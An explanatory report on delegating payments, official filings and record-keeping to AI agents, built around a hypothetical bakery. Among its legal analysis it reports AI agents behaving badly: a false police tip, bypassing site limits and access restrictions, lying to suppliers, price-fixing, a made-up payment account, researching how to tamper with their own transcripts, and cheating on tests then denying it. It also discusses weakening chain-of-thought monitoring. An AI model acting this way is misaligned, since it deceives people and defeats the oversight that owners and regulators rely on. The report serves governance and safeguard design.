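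In October 2026, EMVCo, the technical body for card payment standards, asked for comments on a draft framework for payments by AI agents. The framework would let the companies involved in a card payment see what the consumer had authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

### Capped cards and crypto wallets

With a capped card, the bank keeps the money and can refuse any payment. The owner can freeze the card and may be able to dispute a charge afterwards. Anyone who has the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet, however, can transfer its money. The network carries out a correctly signed transfer without checking whether the owner wanted it.

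If a prompt injection makes the agent reveal the key, a thief can empty the wallet. The bakery still legally owns the money, but would have to find the thief to recover it. Halborn's *Securing Agent to Agent Payments* warns that people generally cannot reverse such a transfer. The issuer of a stablecoin, a token meant to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar, can sometimes freeze stolen coins, but only if it acts before the thief exchanges them.

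Wallets suit very small payments, such as a fraction of a cent per database request, where card fees would exceed the price. A capped card is safer for buying flour. If the bakery needs a wallet, it should hold only enough for the next order, and the bakery could use a smart contract that blocks payments to anyone not on its supplier list. The bakery should also keep the wallet's key away from the language model. Under AP2's suggested design, ordinary code checks each mandate before signing it with the agent's key. Card companies are also entering this market. PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) reported that Visa launched a new version of its wallet for AI agents, Visa CLI, in November 2026.

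Criminals can also take over an AI tool that has useful access. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea (*FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft...*, The Record, 2026). According to Binance's investigation, which Futurism covered in November 2026, the hackers prepared for months, using sham job interviews and a hijacked AI tool. In *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the only new element was the victim's own AI tool and that the other steps needed no AI.

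### The largest possible loss

Four bakery orders of $4,900 come to $19,600, which leaves $400 of the $20,000 monthly cap. A fifth would bring the total to $24,500, so the payment system must refuse it even though it is below the $5,000 order cap.

The monthly cap matters more than the order cap if someone hijacks the agent. Suppose the bakery has $150,000 in its main account and a $25,000 overdraft:

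| What the agent can use | Most it could spend |
|---|---|
| A wallet containing $5,000 | $5,000, until the bakery refills it |
| A card with both caps, for one calendar month | $20,000 |
| A card with both caps, from 1 October to 31 December | $60,000 |
| A card with only the order cap, for 30 orders | $150,000 |
| The main account | $175,000, possibly in one payment |

These are the largest amounts the agent could spend. The bakery would lose less if it received usable flour or recovered some of the money. *How to Count AIs* (2026) predicts that principals will find that they can trust AI agents only to an extent, and will not want to give them unlimited access to their bank accounts.

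The caps have two weaknesses. A hijacked agent could spend $20,000 on 31 October and another $20,000 on 1 November, because the monthly total resets at midnight. A limit on spending in any 30-day period would prevent this. Two orders arriving at the same moment could also defeat the cap. If the agent has spent $14,700 and sends two orders for $4,900, the payment system might check each one against the old total and approve both. It should reserve the money for the first order before it checks the second. AP2 forbids agents to reuse a mandate while an earlier order is pending, but it allows rather than requires payment companies to reject overlapping orders.

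Separate budgets for each supplier can also add up to more than the owner intended. If the bakery set a monthly budget of $20,000 for each of five suppliers, the agent could spend $100,000 a month. The payments company Dakota therefore requires an overall spending limit when a customer adds a payee to an existing agent's list.

A spending cap does not limit every loss an AI agent can cause. If an agent sends $4,000 through an intermediary under sanctions, the resulting fine could be much larger than the payment.

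### Who bears an unauthorised payment

Payment law protects customers much better against thieves than against people they have trusted with their money. If a stranger steals a bakery's card number, the bank usually bears most of the loss, but if the bakery gives the card to its AI agent and the agent buys too much flour, the bakery usually has to pay.

In the United States, the Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50. The limit also covers business cards, but a company with cards for ten or more employees can agree to accept more liability. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. A bakery that gave its card to an AI agent would therefore struggle to argue that an order was unauthorised merely because the agent broke a private instruction.

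The federal Regulation E protects consumers, but not businesses, when they use debit cards and electronic transfers. A consumer who loses her card is liable for at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the loss, and usually at most $500 if she takes longer. Her liability for later transfers can be unlimited if she ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days. But if she gives her card and PIN to a friend who withdraws more than she allowed, she bears the whole loss until she tells the bank to stop accepting the friend's transactions.

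The same would probably apply if she gave her banking login to an AI agent. She would have supplied the means of access if the agent were legally comparable to the friend, or made the transfer herself if it were legally her tool. A payment caused by a criminal's prompt injection is harder to classify, because she never gave the criminal access. She could argue that the criminal started the transfer, and the bank could reply that it came from software she had authorised.

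Transfers from American business accounts fall under separate rules in Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. The bank ordinarily bears the loss from an unauthorised transfer, but the loss can shift to the customer if the two had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. The bakery could then recover only by proving that the thief had not obtained access through someone it trusted with payments or through a source it controlled. That would be hard to prove if the thief had hijacked the bakery's own AI agent.

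The EU's second Payment Services Directive and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 generally require the bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If a card is lost or stolen, the customer may have to bear the first €50 of the loss in the EU or £35 in the UK. A customer who acted fraudulently, or was grossly negligent in protecting the login details, may have to bear the whole loss. Larger businesses can agree to less protection, but the UK rules protect the smallest businesses much as they protect consumers.

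A payment counts as authorised if the customer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. A signed mandate would be good evidence that the bakery had consented to payments within the mandate's limits and not to payments above them. Giving the agent a password provides no such evidence and may break the bank's rules, which could help the bank argue that the customer was grossly negligent.

Since October 2024, British banks have also had to reimburse many people tricked by fraudsters into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 a claim. The scheme covers consumers, very small businesses and small charities. The rules are written for cases where the fraudster deceived a person, so it is unclear whether the bakery could recover its money if its software alone accepted a false invoice.

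All these protections depend on a bank or card company that can refund the customer. They offer little help to a bakery whose AI agent sends cryptocurrency from a wallet it controls.

### What agents have done with budgets

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun, Nian and colleagues (2025) had language models bargain over 100 real products, including electronics and vehicles. The buyer's agent knew the retail price and its user's budget, while the seller's agent knew the wholesale price. Some buyers' agents agreed to prices above their budgets, and some paid more than the retail price when the budget allowed it. Agents with larger budgets tended to settle sooner instead of pressing for a better price.

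These results suggest that the bakery should not tell its agent to spend up to $5,000 on flour worth $3,000. It could give the agent a target price of $3,000 and keep the $5,000 cap in the payment system, which can block any payment above that amount without influencing the negotiation.

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs had an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. The largest drop came after the agent bought metal cubes and sold them for less than they cost. It also let customers talk it into discounts and did not accept an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

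A spending cap would have limited these losses but not prevented them, because most came from poor pricing. For a time, the agent also told customers to pay into an account it had made up. The bakery should therefore control the payment details its agent gives customers as carefully as the payments the agent makes.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5 ran the shop with better tools for tracking costs and stock, and weeks with losses became rare. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to procedures, such as requiring the agent to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Adding an AI manager helped less, because it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. When The Wall Street Journal tried a version of the agent in its newsroom, reporters persuaded it to give away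 nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5.

In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into about $8,000 on average over a simulated year of running a vending machine, more than any model it had previously tested. The model was told to make as much money as it could. It lied to suppliers, promised a customer a refund that it never sent, and agreed with competing agents to raise prices. A real business whose agent fixed prices could face fines far above any spending limit on the agent's card.

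## Filing documents with courts, registries and agencies

When a bakery's AI agent orders flour, the bakery promises to pay for it, and a bad order usually costs only the bakery money. When the agent fills in the bakery's tax return, someone must also tell the government that the figures are true, and the government may act on them without checking. A false filing can mislead a judge or lead the police to suspect someone who has never dealt with the bakery.

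Many official forms require a person to vouch for their contents. Under American federal law, a person can usually do this without a notary by signing and dating a declaration, under penalty of perjury, that the contents are true. Anyone who wilfully signs such a declaration without believing an important statement in it commits a crime.

The rules that bind a bakery to orders its owner never saw cannot make her believe a statement she never read. Agency law has long accepted that people cannot delegate some acts. For example, an assistant can deliver the owner's witness statement to a court but cannot swear to what the owner saw.

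### Who may prepare, sign and submit

Preparing a filing means collecting the facts and drafting the document. The person who signs it takes responsibility for its contents, and submitting it delivers it to the official body. An AI agent can do much of the preparation, but American federal rules require a person to approve and sign each of these filings:

| Filing | Preparing | Signing | Submitting |
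|---|---|---|---|
| Brief in a federal court | The AI agent may draft it | A lawyer, or a party who has no lawyer | The agent may upload a brief the signer has approved, if the court's rules on accounts allow it |
| Federal income tax return | The agent may fill it in | The taxpayer, or an officer of a company | Tax software or an approved filing company may send it once the taxpayer has signed |
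| Patent application | The agent may draft it | A registered patent lawyer or agent for a company, and each inventor for their own declaration | A person with a Patent Office account |

### Court filings and the practice of law

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer on the case to sign every written motion. A party without a lawyer must sign personally. Whoever presents the document certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims, and that the factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to after investigation. A lawyer who cites a case without looking it up can break the rule even if she honestly believes the case exists.

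Electronic filing makes it easier to use a person's signature without their approval. Under Rule 5, a document filed through a lawyer's account counts as signed by her if she authorised the filing and her name is in the signature block. An AI agent with her password could file a brief she had neither seen nor authorised. The brief would not legally carry her signature, but it would look the same to the court as one she had approved.

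If a miller took the bakery's money and never delivered the flour, the AI agent could collect the orders and draft a complaint. But if the bakery is a company, neither the agent nor the owner could file the complaint in federal court. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993) that companies can appear there only through licensed lawyers. Many states' small claims courts let companies appear without a lawyer.

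States prohibit people without a licence from practising law for others, which limits how far a software vendor can replace the lawyer. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), the Ninth Circuit considered a website that prepared bankruptcy papers from customers' answers. The program decided which property to claim as protected from creditors and added the legal citations. The court held that the program's sellers had practised law without a licence, because the program did much more than clerical work. On that reasoning, a vendor is safer if its software copies the bakery's answers into a form than if the software chooses the bakery's legal claims.

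Regulators and private companies have since challenged AI services on related grounds. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order requiring DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000 and stop claiming without evidence that its service worked as well as a human lawyer. In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping a woman try to reopen a case she had settled.

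### Tax returns

A taxpayer who signs an American income tax return declares under penalty of perjury that she has examined it and that, to the best of her knowledge and belief, it is true, correct and complete. An officer makes a similar declaration for a company. An owner who lets an AI agent file a return she has not read would therefore be falsely declaring that she had examined it, even if every figure were right.

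The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) lets someone else enter the signature on a tax return. If the bakery uses an accountant, its officer can examine the finished return and sign an authorisation form. The accountant's firm then enters a number that serves as the officer's electronic signature, but it must have the signed form before it sends the return. People who use tax software at home usually enter their own number, and an AI agent with access to their computer could type it just as easily.

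Appointing a representative does not remove the need for a human. The IRS has its own power of attorney form, but taxpayers can use it to appoint only individuals who are eligible to represent them, such as lawyers, accountants and the tax advisers the IRS licenses as enrolled agents. Even these representatives can sign a person's income tax return only in limited circumstances, such as when the person is too ill to sign.

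Blaming the software rarely helps a taxpayer. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the US Tax Court upheld a penalty against a man who had relied on TurboTax, and remarked that such software is "only as good as the information one inputs into it". If the bakery's AI agent leaves $40,000 of profit off the company's return, the bakery underpays by $8,400 at the federal corporate rate of 21%. A 20% negligence penalty would add $1,680, plus interest. An AI agent can also make errors when the information it is given is correct, but the declaration has no exception for them.

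### Patent and company filings

If the bakery invents a new way to freeze croissant dough, its AI agent can search earlier patents and draft an application. Each inventor must then sign a declaration that they believe they are an original inventor. A wilfully false declaration can lead to a fine or up to five years in prison. If the bakery is a company, a patent lawyer or agent registered with the US Patent and Trademark Office must sign most of the other documents in the application.

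The Patent Office is stricter than the IRS about how people sign. Its rules require signers to enter their own electronic signatures, so a lawyer cannot have a secretary or an AI agent type hers. In April 2024 guidance on AI, the Office explained that under its existing rules, only natural persons can hold its online accounts, and relying on an AI tool's accuracy does not count as a reasonable inquiry.

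The lawyer has to check facts as well as legal citations. A model drafting a bakery's patent application might write that the dough "kept for 90 days at −18 °C" when nobody had tested it. Only someone who knows what happened in the kitchen can catch that mistake. Patent applications may include predicted results, but applicants must not present them as experiments they have carried out.

Even a form whose answers rarely change can require a personal signature. A Delaware corporation files an annual report that lists its address and directors, and an officer or director who knowingly makes a false statement in it commits perjury. An AI agent could copy last year's answers, but it might not know that a director has since resigned.

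### Signatures without review

In early 2025, three lawyers suing Walmart over a hoverboard fire filed motions citing nine cases, eight of which did not exist. One of them, Rudwin Ayala, had asked his firm's AI tool to add case law to a draft. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a federal judge in Wyoming fined him $3,000 and removed him from the case. The judge fined the other two lawyers $1,000 each because their signatures were on the motions and they had not checked the citations either.

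Having more lawyers work on a filing does not necessarily make it more likely that someone checks it, since each may assume that another has. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer at one firm used AI tools to prepare an outline, and a second firm put the outline's contents into a brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. The special master, a retired judge handling disputes in the case, wrote that he had been "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by the cases until he looked them up. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,100 towards the other side's costs.

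Penalties have since risen in some courts. In March 2026, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined two Tennessee lawyers $15,000 each in *Whiting v. City of Athens* for briefs with more than two dozen false citations or misrepresentations. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), an Alabama judge had concluded that fines were not deterring false citations, and instead disqualified three lawyers from the case.

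These sanctions show that courts can hold signers responsible, but also that signers may not read a document even when they are responsible for it. A signature only identifies whom to punish, so the bakery needs other evidence that this person reviewed the document. It could ask its lawyer for a list of the cited cases, with a link to each one and the passage that supports the argument. Software can check that a case exists, but the lawyer still has to read the passage, because a real case may not support the claim.

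### The false tip in Philadelphia

A lawyer who signs a brief puts her licence and money at risk, whereas a public tip form has to accept information from strangers. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through the Philadelphia police's web page on unsolved murders. WADK's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it might have information about a case, claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch.

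Anthropic was having the model invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages, and nobody had asked it to report a crime. The company had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But as WADK reported, these instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

The instructions failed because they allowed anything they did not forbid. A test designer might think to forbid purchases and the use of passwords but not foresee a murder inquiry. It would have been safer to forbid all submissions except those to a list of test forms, and to use controls outside the model to block all others. The bakery could do the same by letting its agent read any government website but submit only the forms on a list.

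The law on false reports also assumes a human author. In Pennsylvania, a person commits a crime by claiming to give the police information about an offence while knowing they have none. The model that sent the tip had no information, but software cannot be convicted, and no human at Anthropic appears to have known about the tip at the time.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model submitted it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

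The tip did little damage because the police system flagged it as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators. Officials did not explain why it was flagged. The police said that a person reviews every tip before investigators follow it up, and that investigators treat a tip as an unproven lead. These checks make harm from a false tip less likely, but they take staff time, and AI agents could send far more tips than people do. The delay would have mattered much more if the tip had passed the spam filter, since investigators could have spent weeks looking for a person the model had made up.

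Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) lists the tip among several kinds of unintended behaviour. Claude had also used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access. Some cases involved websites run by US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier in the year.

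One of the agencies was the State Department. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that an Anthropic model had submitted 20 applications for temporary visas through the department's public online form, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them, and an official said the model had not hacked its systems. The standard form requires applicants to sign it themselves, even if someone else filled it in. But if a website accepts a click as a signature, the agency may be unable to tell who clicked.

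Anthropic ended the testing process that produced the tip and said it had improved its monitoring. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Cutting off access is a strong measure for a test, but a business whose agent has to file real forms cannot do the same.

The White House responded by telling AI companies that they must disclose such incidents immediately and repair the harm. Officials called this process "not optional", but Curi and colleagues noted that they did not explain how they would enforce it. A bakery whose agent sends a false form should tell the agency as soon as it finds out, without waiting for such a rule, because the agency may already be acting on the form.

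### A signature on each filing or a standing authorisation

The bakery could have a person sign every filing, or approve a type of filing once and let software submit each new one. Some filings, such as its income tax return, legally require a personal signature, so a person must sign each one. For other filings, the bakery could use the IRS's arrangement for payroll taxes as a model. An employer can sign a form authorising a payroll company to sign and file certain employment tax returns until the employer withdraws the authority. The employer remains responsible for making sure the company files the returns and pays the tax.

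That form authorises a company that can be sued, so the bakery could not use it to appoint an AI agent directly, but it could hire a payroll company that uses one. The arrangement also shows that a tax authority will accept a standing authorisation for repetitive returns when someone identifiable takes responsibility for them.

Individual signatures work best when each document is different and the signer knows the facts. An owner who reads a permit application may notice that the agent has drawn the pavement on the wrong side of the road. Someone who knew the street might have corrected Mona's sketch before it reached the Swedish police. But if the owner has to sign forty nearly identical forms a month, approval fatigue will make her signature a much weaker check.

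A standing authorisation lets the owner spend that time checking the source of the figures. It also makes her less likely to miss a deadline when she is ill or on holiday. But one mistake can affect every filing. If a wrong setting leaves $600 out of each quarterly payroll return, the bakery will owe $2,400 after a year, plus any interest and penalties. Reading the first return carefully would prevent more of that loss than glancing at all four.

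The authorisation should name the form the software may file, the records that supply the figures and the date on which the authority ends. It should also require the software to stop if something unusual happens. For example, a bakery could require the owner's approval if a quarter's payroll tax differs from the previous quarter's by more than 10%. That check would catch a sudden error but not one that had been there from the start, so someone should still compare a few returns with the payroll records each year.

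How much review a filing needs also depends on whether the bakery could correct it later:

| Filing | How to correct it | What a correction may not undo |
|---|---|---|
| Court brief | Withdraw or replace it and tell the court | A fine, a missed deadline or a ruling based on the error |
| Tax return | File an amended return | Interest and penalties on tax paid late |
| Patent application | Fix obvious slips, or withdraw it before publication | Technical details missing on the filing date, or secrecy after publication |
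| Police tip | Tell the police that it is false | Time spent investigating it, or harm to a person it led them to suspect |

The deadline for a correction can be short. An opponent who plans to ask for sanctions under Rule 11 must first give the signer 21 days to withdraw or correct the document, but the signer has no such grace period if the judge raises the problem. The Patent Office usually publishes an application 18 months after the earliest filing date, and the bakery cannot make its dough-freezing method secret again after that. The bakery also cannot add a missing step to the original application and keep the original filing date for that step.

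The bakery could reasonably give the AI agent a standing authorisation to file payroll returns, because they draw on existing records and the bakery can amend them. A person should review and sign its court documents, patent applications and income tax returns each time. The same should apply to any complaint that accuses someone else, even if the form has no space for a signature. If the agent reported a miller to the food safety authorities over contamination it had only inferred, the miller could lose customers before anyone tested the flour.

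## Supervising the agent and keeping records

The bakery's owner can correct a wrong order or a false form only if she finds out about it. If the mistake leads to a dispute, she may have to prove months later what she had allowed the agent to do and what it did. Good records help with both, but someone has to read them, and the agent's own account of its reasons may be wrong.

### What a record must show

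Suppose a miller demands $4,900 for flour and the bakery replies that its agent had no authority to order it. A copy of the order would show that the agent placed it, but not whether the owner had authorised it. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu argue that a record must also capture the authority the agent relied on, the conditions attached to it, and when in the process the decision to act was made. If several agents handled the task, a reader should be able to trace the authority back through each of them to the principal.

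A full entry for the order might look like this:

| Item | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Grant no. 3, which the owner signed on 1 September 2026 | Signed delegation credential |
| Scope at 09:14 on 14 October | Supplier list version 4; $5,000 an order; $20,000 a month; ends 31 December; not withdrawn | Payment system |
| October spending | $9,800 before the order, $14,700 after it | Payment system |
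| Instruction | "Order enough bread flour for two weeks", sent 13 October, 17:40 | Platform |
| Software | Model name and version; standing instructions, version 12 | Platform |
| Information | Stock count of 9 sacks; quotes of $4,900, $5,060 and $5,150 from three approved mills, with copies | Platform |
| Human approval | Required above $4,000; the owner opened the quotes at 09:10 and approved the order at 09:12 | Approval screen |
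| Act | Order no. 1187, sent 09:14: 120 sacks at $40, plus $100 for delivery | Platform and miller |
| Stated reason | "Lowest of three quotes" | Agent |
| Result | Miller accepted at 09:15 and delivered on 16 October; one sack was torn; the bakery paid $4,860 on 13 November | Miller and payment system |

The entry records the agent's limits at the moment it acted because the owner may change them later. If she raised the order cap to $8,000 in November, her current settings would not help a court decide whether an October order was within the agent's authority.

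Copies of the information the agent used help show whether a mistake came from its decision or from bad data. If the bakery really had 90 sacks in the storeroom, the stock count was at fault. The copies would also show whether a miller's warning about almonds had reached the bakery, which matters if a court treats the bakery as knowing what its software received.

A company should record its approval of an agent's act in the same entry as the act. Some companies let staff approve an agent's requests in a messaging service such as Slack. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that this separates the approval from the settings it changed. People can edit or delete the message, and the company may then struggle to show what it authorised.

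### Who keeps the log

The agent, the platform it runs on and the counterparty can each log the same order. The agent's log is the least reliable because the agent may be able to change it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had done extensive research on how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. They wrongly believed that the test's scorer would check how they had reached their answers.

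The bakery should therefore have the platform write the main log and store it where the agent cannot change it. The platform can record each request the agent sends and each reply it receives, whatever the agent later reports. But it will miss anything the agent does through another channel, such as a personal e-mail account that the owner forgot to disconnect. The company that runs the platform would also have little reason to include its hidden instructions in the bakery's copy of the log if those instructions favoured one mill.

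| Log | Good evidence of | Weak evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's | What the agent reported about its aims and progress | Whether the report was true |
| The platform's | What the agent sent and received through the platform, and when | Acts through other channels, or faults of the platform's own operator |
| The counterparty's | What the counterparty received and accepted | What the bakery had authorised |

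The logs are most convincing when they agree even though people with opposing interests keep them. The miller would profit from recording a larger order and the bakery from recording a smaller one, so matching entries for 120 sacks are strong evidence that the order was for 120. If the platform's log shows 12 sacks and the miller's shows 120, the bakery at least knows to look for an error between the two systems.

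### Detecting changes to the record

A log can reveal later changes if each entry contains a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text of the entry before it. If someone changes $4,900 to $4,400 in entry 512, the entry no longer matches the fingerprint in entry 513. The bakery could hide the change by recalculating every later entry, so it should send the latest fingerprint to its accountant or a timestamping service each evening. Anyone can then check that the entries up to that point have not changed since. The method cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it.

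Fingerprints also make records easier to use in court. Under Rule 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a qualified person can certify in writing that a copy of electronic data matches the original, usually by comparing the fingerprints of the two files. The bakery then usually does not need to call a technician to testify about the copying.

The record must also link the permission to the act. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* (Bucci, Caballero and Karp) describes a system that signed permissions and requests as separate documents. An attacker attached a different request to a valid set of permissions. The operators fixed this with a single signature that covered both documents. If the bakery signed its grant and its orders separately, a thief could attach an order for his own goods to the bakery's genuine grant, and both signatures would be valid.

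### Retention, privacy and the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for the systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applications or assess people's credit. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Their suppliers and the organisations that use them must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

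These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk rules, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026):

| High-risk system | Original date | Date since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

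Buying flour is not on the list of high-risk uses, so these rules would not require a bakery in Lyon to log its agent's orders. If the bakery used the same agent to rank job applicants, it would probably have to keep logs from December 2027.

Six months is also too short for most commercial disputes. Under the sales law of most American states, a miller has four years to sue over an unpaid order, and in England it has six. The bakery should keep order records for at least that long, and tax records for as long as the tax authority requires. If someone threatens to sue, the bakery must stop automatic deletion of relevant records. American federal courts can penalise a party that loses irreplaceable electronic evidence because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it. Delaware's proposed AI company would have record-keeping duties of its own.

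Privacy law favours shorter retention. An agent that reads the bakery's inbox will see customers' allergies and employees' sick notes, and a log that copies everything will include them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and people can often have their data erased unless the organisation needs it for a legal claim. The bakery could keep the order entries for four years and delete unrelated e-mails after a few weeks. It should never log passwords or full card numbers, because anyone who stole the log could use them.

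### When a person should approve an act

The owner can approve every act in advance, approve only those above a threshold, or review them afterwards. Approving every act may be less safe than it seems, because frequent requests cause the prompt fatigue that South and colleagues warned of, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Bucci and colleagues note that people who receive too many requests may also grant broad authority just to stop the interruptions.

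Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove that users were careless. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole pieces of work.

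Anthropic also tested people's attention directly. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped only 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An AI classifier that reviews each action stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

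Anthropic sells Claude Code and has a commercial reason to interrupt its users less. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, and an owner spending her own money might read the requests more carefully. But by Anthropic's count, 62% of users working on real projects had switched off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about a type of command.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose which to use, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

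These results mean that a click on "approve" is weak evidence of human control. A court or auditor should ask what the approver saw, how long she looked at it and how many other requests she handled that day. The sample entry therefore includes when the owner opened the quotes and when she approved the order.

A threshold keeps the number of requests low enough for her to read each one. If the bakery requires approval for orders above $4,000, the $20,000 monthly cap limits the agent to four such orders. But a hijacked agent could still spend the full $20,000 without asking, by placing five orders of exactly $4,000. The bakery should also require approval once the agent's spending in any seven days passes, say, $6,000.

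Some acts, such as accusing a supplier, need approval even if they cost nothing. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who relies on the automated check for all his own coding but reviews Claude's work himself when it affects other teams. The bakery could similarly let its agent compare prices without approval but have the owner read any public statement before the agent sends it.

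Reviewing the agent's acts afterwards suits those the bakery can easily undo, but checking everything takes a long time. Suppose that on a typical day the agent reads 100 e-mails and web pages, sends 18 messages and places two small orders. If the owner spends 30 seconds on each item the agent read, a minute on each message and five minutes on each order, the review takes 50 + 18 + 10 = 78 minutes. Over 22 working days, that is almost 29 hours, which may be more time than the agent saves her.

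She could instead check all the orders and messages but only ten randomly chosen items from the 100 the agent read. The review would then take 33 minutes a day, or about 12 hours a month. Sampling works well for faults that recur. If the agent misreads five of the 100 items every day, she has about a 42% chance of seeing one of those mistakes on the first day and a 93% chance within five days. But she has a 90% chance of missing a mistake that happens only once, so sampling is a poor safeguard against rare but serious errors.

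Review afterwards can also come too late if agents learn from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents, based on six frontier models, could cheat on a task to pass an automated check. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. If the bakery uses several agents, it should keep rejected work out of the files they share, and let only people and the monitoring software read the full log.

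### What records cannot show

The agent's stated reason is the least reliable line in the sample entry. The agent might write "lowest of three quotes" when the vendor's hidden instructions had led it to favour that mill. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act, and companies often have another AI system check it for signs of trouble. But Cheong and colleagues caution that this reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

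Supervising AI systems is getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, studies monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that such oversight matters more because developers cannot yet guarantee that AI systems will behave as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), which covers AISI's tests of frontier models before their release, reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

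OpenAI expects the trend to continue, concluding that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Pachocki (2026) reports in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that better basic training improves models' ability to reason without writing anything down, and that later stages of training can increase their ability to control what they do write. Both abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability.

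Asking the agent afterwards what it did cannot replace supervision and records. Constantin (2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*) reported that all five models in an AISI test cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

How often agents cheat on more ordinary work depends heavily on the model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, gives the average share of runs in which an agent cheated across 25 scenarios. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) reported further results from the same test:

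| Model | Share of runs with cheating | Expected number in 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 0.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% | 9 |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% | 25 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | 31 |

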